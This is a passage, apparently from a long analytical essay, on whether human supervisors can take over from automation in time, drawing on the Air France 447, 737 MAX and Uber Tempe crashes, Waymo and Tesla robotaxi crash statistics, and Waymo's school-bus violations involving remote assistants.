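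The captain returned at about 2:11:42, when the aircraft was already descending at 10,000 feet per minute. The recording ended at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

The crew would almost certainly have saved the aircraft if they had simply kept the engine power and the angle of the nose steady. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and all three speed readings agreed again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected.

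The BEA found serious faults in the crew's training and in the cockpit. Both copilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. The cockpit displayed no message that the speed readings were unreliable. The flight director, which shows pilots where to point the nose, disappeared and came back several times, and sometimes indicated that they should raise the nose. The stall warning stopped when the measured speeds became invalid and started again when the pilot flying finally lowered the nose, which was the correct response. In earlier incidents, other crews had also tended to treat the stall warning as false.

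Fifteen of Casner's 16 pilots also got a stall warning when their airspeed readings failed, but 14 of them lowered the nose when it first went off. They did better than the crew of flight 447, although they knew they were in an experiment. Flight 447's copilots were awake and reacted within seconds, so inattention does not explain the crash. They did not understand what the aircraft was doing, and the automation had given them little help in working it out.

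### Three seconds on the 737 MAX

Automation caused the emergency in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. A system called MCAS was meant to push the nose down when the aircraft neared a stall, but it relied on a single sensor. On 29 October 2018, that sensor gave a false reading on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were weaker. The aircraft hit the Java Sea less than 12 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

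Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, published its findings on the crash of Lion Air flight 610 in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds to a malfunction of MCAS, the plane's automatic flight control software, according to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*. The crew of flight 610 took about eight seconds, as did another crew who had the same problem on the same aircraft the evening before. MCAS moved the horizontal tail by about 0.27 degrees per second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time, so it would have moved the tail 0.8 degrees in three seconds and 2.2 degrees, close to that limit, in eight.

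Boeing also judged that an MCAS malfunction would not be hazardous or catastrophic, so it did not do the more rigorous analysis that might have exposed the design's weaknesses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Boeing's overestimate of how fast pilots would react therefore also helped a weak design pass as safe.

The crew that flew the evening before landed safely. Fortune (2018) quoted Roger Cox, a retired American crash investigator, who wanted to know why that crew had coped and the next had not. One difference was that the earlier crew had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit who could help. They also switched off the motor that MCAS used to move the tail.

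After the accident, Boeing told airlines to use that switch. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did so on 10 March 2019, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail back by hand. They turned the motor on again, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. The procedure worked only if the crew also controlled their speed and acted early.

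The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined Boeing's reasoning about how pilots would react to a fault. Boeing had tested how pilots responded when the nose went down unexpectedly, but without all the other alerts that a faulty sensor would set off. The NTSB pointed out that the FAA's guidance let manufacturers make assumptions about pilots' reactions without clear instructions on how to account for several alerts at once. A pilot who could recognise one fault in three seconds in a quiet simulator might need much longer with a stall warning going off and conflicting speeds on the displays.

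### The safety driver in Tempe

Uber's crash in Tempe, Arizona, comes closest to Mackworth's test, because the safety driver's main job was to watch. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself at about 44 mph when a woman walked across the road in front of it, pushing a bicycle. The car hit and killed her. The timings come from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

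| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving normally | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds off braking for one second | Still looking down |
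| 1 | Still holding off braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Loses control of the car to the driver | Turns the wheel |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds.

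An attentive driver could probably have stopped in time. The pedestrian was in clear view 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was 350 feet away. A driver who took 2.72 seconds to react, the average in Zhang's review, would have travelled about 177 feet before braking. Braking at 0.92 g, the rate Tempe police calculated was possible on that road, would have taken about another 71 feet, so the car would have stopped about 100 feet short of her. This assumes that the driver saw at once that she was going to cross the car's path, but the spare 100 feet would have allowed for a reaction more than a second and a half slower.

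The software's alert didn't help because it sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. Even if it had sounded 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software first detected the emergency, it would have been too late for an average driver.

Uber had built the system to depend on the safety driver. Its engineers made the software wait a second before braking hard because they worried about false alarms, and they expected the driver to handle real emergencies. But the software did not alert the driver when the wait began. Uber also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving because the two could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

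The NTSB gave the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, but it also blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. The driver had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. If the software had made no dangerous mistake on any of those trips, that record would feel like proof that the car could be left alone, but it would still be statistically consistent with a dangerous mistake on one trip in 25.

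This driver was not the only one who used a phone. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone rule, although it checked the videos only occasionally. Having a safety driver in the car therefore does not guarantee supervision, which matters when comparing the crash rates of Tesla taxis that carry safety monitors with those of driverless cars.

### Better training, cameras and a second person

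Defenders of human supervision reply that each of these accidents had causes that designers and employers can fix. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to stop pushing the nose down repeatedly. American and European regulators now require airline pilots to practise recovering from stalls. The BEA suggested that a display of the wing's angle to the air could have helped the crew of flight 447 understand the warning.

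These changes should prevent repeats of the same accidents. They help less with failures that nobody has thought of, because trainers cannot simulate an unknown fault. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses, and the results from Casner's pilots support her recommendation. The pilots had practiced with puzzling readings at their airlines, but this did not help them, perhaps because the practice covered only a few familiar failures.

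Cameras can help with inattention. After the crash, Uber fitted its cars with a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. In Tempe, a chime after two or three seconds could have made the driver look up in time to brake. But a camera can only detect where someone is looking. Casner's pilots were sitting in front of their instruments when their minds wandered, so a gaze monitor would probably not have caught this.

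A second person can catch what the first one misses, but is better protection against distraction than against shared confusion. Uber used two people per car until the autumn of 2017, when it gave the second person's work to the driver so that it could run more cars. It went back to two after the crash. If each of two people misses a quarter of the signals and their lapses are independent, both will miss the same signal only one time in 16. But in practice lapses are not independent, because two people who share the same displays can be misled in the same way. On flight 447, one copilot noticed the unwanted climb but then turned to the warning messages and calling the captain, and neither man ever mentioned the stall.

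The unions' best reply is that pilots usually have more time. A driver may have three seconds, whereas the crew of Qantas flight 32 had 50 minutes to work through their checklists. Bainbridge's rule that a person can take over if there are several minutes to think also favours pilots. However, height alone does not guarantee that time. Flight 447 was seven miles up, but the continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, because the pilot's first reaction made things worse. Near the ground, as on the 737 MAX, a crew may have to act correctly within seconds to gain the minutes they need. If the lone pilots in EASA's experiments had faced such an emergency, they would have been tired, and their colleague would have just woken up.

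### A supervisor who arrives late

A remote assistant who steps in only when a car sends a request does not have to watch for hours, so staying alert is much less of a problem, and staying in practice is less of one too. If Waymo's cars need about two assisted stops a minute in total and about 70 assistants are on duty, each assistant handles one roughly every 35 minutes, which is often enough to stay familiar with ordinary requests.

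A remote assistant who relies on the software's alerts can't help until the software detects a problem. In the Tempe crash, the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. With a quarter-second delay in each direction, a remote assistant would have had 0.7 seconds to look, decide and respond. Nobody can do that reliably, so the assistant would probably not have prevented the crash.

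A supervisor who has not been watching also starts without knowing what is happening. The captain of flight 447 returned to the cockpit 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. He was experienced and could feel the aircraft shaking, but the BEA concluded that he could hardly have diagnosed the problem without knowing what had led up to it. The copilots could tell him only that they had lost control and had tried everything. By about 2:12, less than half a minute after he returned, only an exceptionally purposeful crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered control.

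A remote pilot called to an aircraft in trouble would face the same difficulty and couldn't feel the shaking. Designers can help by showing the pilot what happened in the minutes before the call, as Waymo does by letting its assistants rewind a car's video. They can also have the software call early, while the aircraft is still flying normally, but this means more false alarms and more work for each supervisor.

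Until the supervisor on the ground understood the situation, the aircraft would have to keep itself under control, even with the failed sensors or damaged systems that had prompted the call. The supervisor would then have time to help choose where to land, but the call will probably come too late if the aircraft can't stay under control that long.

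## What the crash record of driverless taxis shows

Crash statistics show how well Waymo's robotaxis avoid collisions when no human can intervene in time. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes how far its cars drive with nobody at the wheel, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Nobody can calculate a crash rate without that mileage, so most of what follows is about Waymo.

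### 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta with no human driver in the car. Waymo compares their crash rate with that of human drivers on comparable roads, and counts every crash regardless of who caused it.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Expected at the human rate | Observed |
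|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | About 1,024 | About 183 |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | About 437 | About 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | About 58 | About 3 |

The last two columns come from Waymo's percentages. In the bottom row, Waymo reports 94.82% fewer crashes than the benchmark, or 55 fewer:

expected crashes = 55 ÷ 0.9482 ≈ 58

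observed crashes = 58 − 55 = 3

The city figures imply that two of the three happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

Three is a small number, so luck may have played a part. A fleet that averaged almost nine such crashes over this distance could have had only three by chance, but even nine would be about 85% fewer than 58. A bigger concern is that Waymo counts an injury as serious only if a police report confirms it, and records the case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If ten more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 78%.

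The injury figures rest on far more crashes, and the largest reductions were in crashes with other vehicles at intersections and with pedestrians. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate, and seven with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected. These now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

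Waymo's advantage has held up as the fleet has grown. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study from the company, covered the first 56.7 million miles and found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The reduction is still 96% after almost five times the distance. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so more than a third of the total dates from the first half of 2026.

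### How to build a human benchmark

Comparing robotaxis with human drivers is difficult because people don't report all their crashes. Robotaxi companies must report theirs to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and until June 2025 they had to include any contact that caused even slight damage. NHTSA estimates that human drivers fail to report more than half of crashes that only damage property and about 32% of those that injure someone.

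Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage figures for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways because its cars have driven few miles on them, and then makes two adjustments.

The first corrects for unreported injuries. If the police hear about only 68 of every 100 injury crashes, the true number is the reported number divided by 0.68. The benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles corresponds to about 2.56 police-reported ones. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The correction is a national average, which may not be accurate for these cities. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so it may understate its advantage in those categories.

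The other adjustment is for location. Suppose a city has a busy centre, where people have six injury crashes per million miles, and quiet suburbs, where they have two. If people drive 20% of their miles in the centre, their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet drives 80% of its miles there, the fair comparison is with people who drive in the same places:

0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2

Waymo does this for many small areas in each city. The method is sound, but it changes the benchmark a lot. Waymo can't do the same for time of day because the mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do more of their driving at night than other cars do, the benchmark is too low and the comparison is unfair to Waymo.

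The comparison uses the number of vehicles in crashes, rather than the number of crashes, for both robotaxis and human drivers. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two vehicles. Nationally, human drivers have 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure makes human drivers look much safer than they are.

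### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, checked Waymo's record by removing the robotaxi crashes that people would not have reported, rather than by estimating how many crashes people fail to report (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). The researchers read each crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and famous name.

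The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents on private property, those in which a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate hitting a car. They judged 159 of the remaining 736 serious enough to report, counting doubtful cases as serious. Waymo's cars were involved in 89 of these, including 64 with no driver.

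Waymo's taxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective. The researchers consider their count conservative, partly because the police were involved in only 68% of the crashes they felt sure were reportable. But the police were also involved in 16% of the crashes they judged too minor, and there were many more of these. In total, the police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, somewhat more than the 159 that the researchers counted. If the count of 64 for Waymo is too low in the same proportion, its crash rate was 64% lower than that of human drivers instead of 68%, so the result doesn't depend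 much on this judgement.

The study also found no sign that robotaxis cause other drivers to hit them from behind by braking oddly, as is commonly suspected. In two-vehicle crashes, other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 13 times, and Waymo's cars ran into the back of someone else twice. Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human drivers were, though with so few crashes the true difference could be zero.

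### Why San Francisco looks so different

The two sources broadly agree overall but differ sharply in some cities:

| City | Injury crashes, Waymo's count to June 2026 | All police-reportable crashes, IIHS, 2021–2024 | Injury crashes, IIHS, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer | 82% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer | 78% fewer |
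| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more | None in 555,000 miles |

The Austin result is based on too few crashes to show whether Waymo is safer than human drivers. Waymo had two crashes there in 555,000 miles, and human drivers would be expected to have 1.9 over the same distance. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin.

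In San Francisco, the 90% figure covers only injuries, while the 35% figure also includes crashes that only damaged property. The reduction in injuries is also large in the IIHS data, but it is based on only five Waymo crashes. The 35% figure is so low because Waymo had about 12% more damage-only crashes per mile than human drivers.

Incomplete police records probably explain much of the San Francisco result. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting might be responsible, and the study's figures support this. People were injured in 53% of recorded human crashes in the San Francisco area, but in only 29% of those in Phoenix. This gap is more likely to come from minor crashes going unrecorded in San Francisco than from crashes there being so much more dangerous. Arizona also requires drivers to report damage above $300, whereas California's threshold is $1,000. The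 researchers judged Waymo's crashes by the same standard everywhere, so missing police reports make only the human drivers look safer.

The gap between 76% and 90% for injury crashes still needs explaining. Waymo's San Francisco benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the IIHS figure of 1.28. The correction for unreported injuries accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and geography probably accounts for much of the rest. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo's cars drove mainly in San Francisco, where the streets are denser. Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive. The official human mileage for the area also jumped by 29% in 2024. The researchers suspect this may be an error, which would make the human crash rate look too low.

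Waymo's benchmark better matches the streets its cars use, while the IIHS benchmark requires less modelling. A cautious estimate of the reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco is 76%, though 90% is plausible.

### Deaths

Neither source shows whether driverless taxis kill fewer people than human drivers do. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same places were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, a rate that would produce 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would still have about a one-in-three chance of having none.

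At least one person has since died in a crash that involved a driverless Waymo. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, reports that on 19 January 2025 a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several cars waiting at a San Francisco junction, including an empty Waymo. The crash killed a 27-year-old man, and police arrested the Tesla's driver. The Waymo had stopped at a red light and was not to blame.

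Koopman points out in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* that people sometimes say "no fatal crashes" when they mean "no at-fault fatal crashes". The human benchmark includes drivers who did nothing wrong, so leaving out a robotaxi's blameless crashes would make it look safer than it is.

Waymo's figures for serious crashes follow the stricter rule, which counts the worst injury to anyone at any point in the crash, even if another car caused it. On 26 July 2026, for example, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and then hit a Waymo. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* reports that the pedestrian was seriously injured. Under Waymo's rule, this would be a serious-injury crash even though its car never touched the pedestrian.

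Waymo's three serious crashes include any fatal ones, so it had at most three fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, unless others went uncounted because police reports were missing. At the human rate in the IIHS data, it would have had about six. The difference is encouraging, but a fleet with the human rate would still have three or fewer by chance about 15% of the time.

Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to publish a separate death rate, and points instead to a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software would not repeat people's fatal mistakes, but simulating human crashes can't reveal new mistakes that only software would make.

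### Tesla with and without a monitor

Tesla has run robotaxis both with and without safety monitors on board, so its record might seem to show whether a monitor helps. It began removing them on 22 January 2026. The crash counts come from NHTSA, but the mileage is patchy:

| Tesla robotaxis | Crashes reported | Miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a monitor, to early 2026 | 14 | About 800,000, an estimate | 17.5 |
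| With a monitor, to September 2026 | 19 | Not published | Unknown |
| Without a monitor, to September 2026 | 24 | Nearly 2 million | About 12 |

The first row comes from Fortune (2026) and the other two from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* in Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla. These figures don't show that monitors are useless, even though the cars crashed less often without one. The difference is small enough to be chance, and one of the mileage figures is an estimate. Tesla's software also changed over this period, and the company presumably removed monitors first where it trusted the software most.

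The crash rate of Tesla's driverless cars has probably fallen. In July, Tesla said the cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). That description was generous, because they had already had at least six reported crashes, or about 16 per million miles. From then until the end of September, they had at most 18 more in about 1.6 million miles, or about 11 per million. Motorhead argues that the cars are getting worse, because their crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but the fleet was also driving much more.

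Tesla's driverless cars probably crash more often than Waymo's. Before removing minor incidents, Teoh and colleagues counted 372 driverless Waymo crashes, or about 7.4 per million miles. Tesla's rate is about 12 per million miles, even though looser reporting rules have left out many minor scrapes since June 2025. The comparison is rough because the cities and years differ.

Comparing Tesla's 12 with the human figure of 4.06 would be misleading, because people leave so many crashes unreported. Some of Tesla's reports also cover very minor incidents. In September, a Tesla in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists this as a minor injury with hospitalisation.

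A fair test of the monitors would need Tesla's monthly mileage in each city, separately for cars with and without a monitor, and separate mileage for the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that the Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months, but without the mileage nobody can tell whether that is a lot.

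In the IIHS data on reportable crashes at all companies, the automated car hit the other party in 17 of 105 crashes with nobody on board to drive (16%) and in 4 of 53 with a safety driver (8%). We would expect this if safety drivers stop the car from hitting things but can't stop others from hitting it. However, the difference could easily be chance, and the companies don't publish how far their cars drive with a safety driver.

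Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had 41 reportable driverless crashes before it stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The study also lacks Cruise's mileage. Uber gave up testing too, after the death in Tempe. Waymo is the company that succeeded, so its record doesn't show how safe the next company's cars will be.

### Objections to the comparison

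Waymo's good crash record on city streets doesn't show how safe its cars would be on freeways or in snow. The company has chosen cities with little snow. Its comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, although it has recalled almost 3,900 cars for driving into construction zones on them, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The benchmark partly accounts for Waymo's choice of locations, because it covers human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. Rain doesn't seem to explain Waymo's lower crash rate, since about 3% of its crashes and 5% of human drivers' crashes happened on wet roads.

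Another objection is that the average driver is a low standard, because the benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. TechSpot notes that an attentive, sober driver would do better than that average. Teoh and colleagues make the same point and say that a crash rate below that of human drivers is not enough to call a robotaxi safe. Waymo replies that it compares its cars with driving as it really is, and that nobody records how many miles people drive sober or drunk.

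Waymo's injury crash rate is 18% of the benchmark, so careful drivers would have to be more than five times as safe as average to match it. If their rate were half the average, Waymo's would still be 64% lower. Waymo's use of newer cars doesn't explain the gap either. In a 25-million-mile insurance study that Waymo cites, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models.

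The objection is much more serious for aviation. A robotaxi has to be safer than licensed drivers as a group, including the worst, whereas an airliner without pilots would have to match two trained, rested and sober professionals whose accident rate is already extremely low.

Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures, because they have no occupants to get hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymos in reportable crashes were empty. But airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set one off were also 82% rarer, so empty cars can't account for much of the difference.

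Empty cars add traffic. Waymo says its miles would have to increase total driving by more than 80% before they caused a net increase in crashes. Waymo's own crash rates imply a much higher threshold, since its cars would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced. This calculation leaves out any crashes the extra traffic might cause among other drivers.

Some harms don't appear in these figures. A Waymo killed a well-known neighbourhood cat in San Francisco in October 2025, and another hit a small dog a week later, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. If a Waymo stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide without touching it, the crash is missing from the comparison. The same is true when a human driver stops suddenly, because police records count only the vehicles that make contact.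 A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine may do serious harm without touching anything, and no benchmark exists for how often human drivers block one.

Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, expects the public to judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old child near a school, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. If an ordinary driver would have slowed down in time, people will not be reassured that Waymo hits fewer pedestrians on average. Such crashes also matter to engineers, because a mistake that a person would not have made can reveal a fault that every car in the fleet shares. Waymo's investigators can correct that fault only if they look at the crash as well as the average.

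But individual cases can also mislead. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* went through Waymo's descriptions of 34 crashes and found none that seemed to be Waymo's fault, but warned that most of these accounts came only from Waymo. Teoh and colleagues, who read similar descriptions, thought Waymo's car was the main cause of five of the 64 driverless crashes and possibly of another five. The average is better evidence of overall safety because it doesn't depend on anyone's account of who was to blame.

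### The people behind the record

The main result holds despite these objections. In the cities where it operates, Waymo's service has far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do. But the service includes remote assistants, roadside crews and people who decide when to take cars off the road.

Researchers can't use federal crash data to compare crashes in which a remote worker had recently helped the car with those in which nobody had. The IIHS data list every driverless Waymo crash as having no operator, even though Waymo uses remote assistance, and the federal form puts remote driving and remote assistance in the same category. Waymo says remote assistance has helped it expand safely.

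We can estimate how much remote staff would have to contribute to account for the whole advantage. At California's rate of one assisted stop for every 200 miles, there would have been about 1.36 million of them in 271.3 million miles. Waymo had 841 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, so the advantage would disappear only if about one in 1,600 of those stops would otherwise have led to an injury crash:

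1,360,000 ÷ 841 ≈ 1,600

That seems unlikely, because a car that gets no answer usually stays where it is. The software is probably the main reason for the low crash rate, as Waymo says. But a taxi service could not work if its cars stayed where they were 1.36 million times, and some of them would block a junction or a fire station.

Waymo has shown only that a taxi doesn't need a driver inside it. It is unknown whether the taxi could operate without any human support, because Waymo has never run its service that way.

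## When remote operators have helped and when they have caused harm

Waymo's crash totals reflect both its software and the people who advise it. To separate their effects, we have to examine each incident for what the vehicle did, what the person did, and what would have happened without that person. Investigators have documented only a few incidents well enough to do this, and in the clearest one the person was wrong.

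### The wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended its stop arms, the hinged signs on its side that signal other traffic to stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus, and then an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

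The software had stopped correctly, and the assistant's answer set the car moving again. Without an answer, the car would probably have stayed where it was, at least for a while, although Waymo's software often resolves its own requests and might have made the same mistake. The software was also partly at fault for needing help, since the morning was clear and dry and most people would recognise a school bus with flashing lights at a glance.

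The software can reject bad advice, but that did not help here either, because it could not determine the answer to its query from its own sensor data.

The NTSB has not explained the assistant's mistake. The four cars that had already gone past may have made the bus look inactive, but that is a guess. The assistant was in the United States, and the car was standing still, so a slow connection would have done no harm. Two common criticisms of remote assistance, overseas staff and slow connections, therefore do not apply. The NTSB has yet to determine a probable cause, although School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* in March (2026).

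Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers. School Bus Fleet reported in the same article that Austin's school district had recorded thousands of such violations in the 2025–26 school year by early March, and that human drivers committed the vast majority.

### A car that tried to get out of the way

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months by then, and the company traced the earlier cases to its software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's recall notice to the regulator, the company had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road.

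In Atlanta on 22 September, a Waymo came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and down the other side. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car passed close to children getting off the bus.

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. The recall report does not mention remote assistance. Remote assistants probably never saw these cases, because the software was confident enough to proceed without requesting help, whereas a driver on board could have braked.

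People away from the road could still have prevented some of the violations by keeping the cars off it. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. In the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers back in the cars.

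Instead, Waymo relied on new software, which it installed across the fleet between 5 and 17 November 2025. Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the school district counted five more violations in November after the update. Some of those cars may not have received the update, but that cannot explain the violations in December, January and March.

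NHTSA is now examining whether the repair worked. In November 2026 it opened a recall query, a formal review of an earlier recall, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations the agency had identified took place after Waymo said it had finished the update. The agency has not published the total number of violations or said what caused the later ones. Some may have resulted from wrong answers by remote operators, like the one on 12 January, and others from a fault that the update missed. Wrong answers would call for better operator training or a better question to the operator, while a missed fault would need better software.

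An assistant chief of the district's police department told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the district had issued Waymo 25 citations between August and early March. Waymo says it has had none since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

It is not clear whether this record is worse than that of human drivers. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and do better than people, according to Education Week (2026). Koopman roughly estimates that they do perhaps ten times worse. Settling the question would require data on how often robotaxis and human drivers each meet a stopped school bus, and how often each fails to stop. Koopman has stronger evidence on what happens after a ticket. He reports that only about 2% of the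 drivers ticketed in Austin offend again, whereas Waymo's cars kept repeating the violation for months.

The NTSB is still investigating. It has added a violation from 25 March 2026 to the inquiry and is also reviewing cases in which automated cars in Austin drove past lowered railway crossing arms and the wrong way on a university campus, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026). The inquiry opened in January 2026, and Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean early 2027 to early 2028. The NTSB can only recommend changes, and Koopman lists several earlier recommendations on automated driving to which NHTSA never responded satisfactorily.

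### After a car hits someone

Eleven days after the wrong answer in Austin, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car queueing near her school and run across the road between two stopped vehicles. The empty Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost at once. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

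The remote assistant became involved after the impact. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) records that the assistant, in Novi, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

No remote operator could have prevented the collision. Waymo told Shepardson that the car had slowed to under 6 mph before it hit the girl. Hard braking, at about 0.8 g, takes roughly 0.6 seconds to slow a car from 17 mph to 6 mph, and the data link alone would have delayed a remote driver's response by about half a second.

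Without the assistant, the car would have stayed in the traffic lane, and one of the adults near the school would probably have called for help. The assistant therefore helped, but only a little. On an empty road at night, the same phone call could matter a great deal. Unlike a remote worker, a driver could have got out to look after the child.

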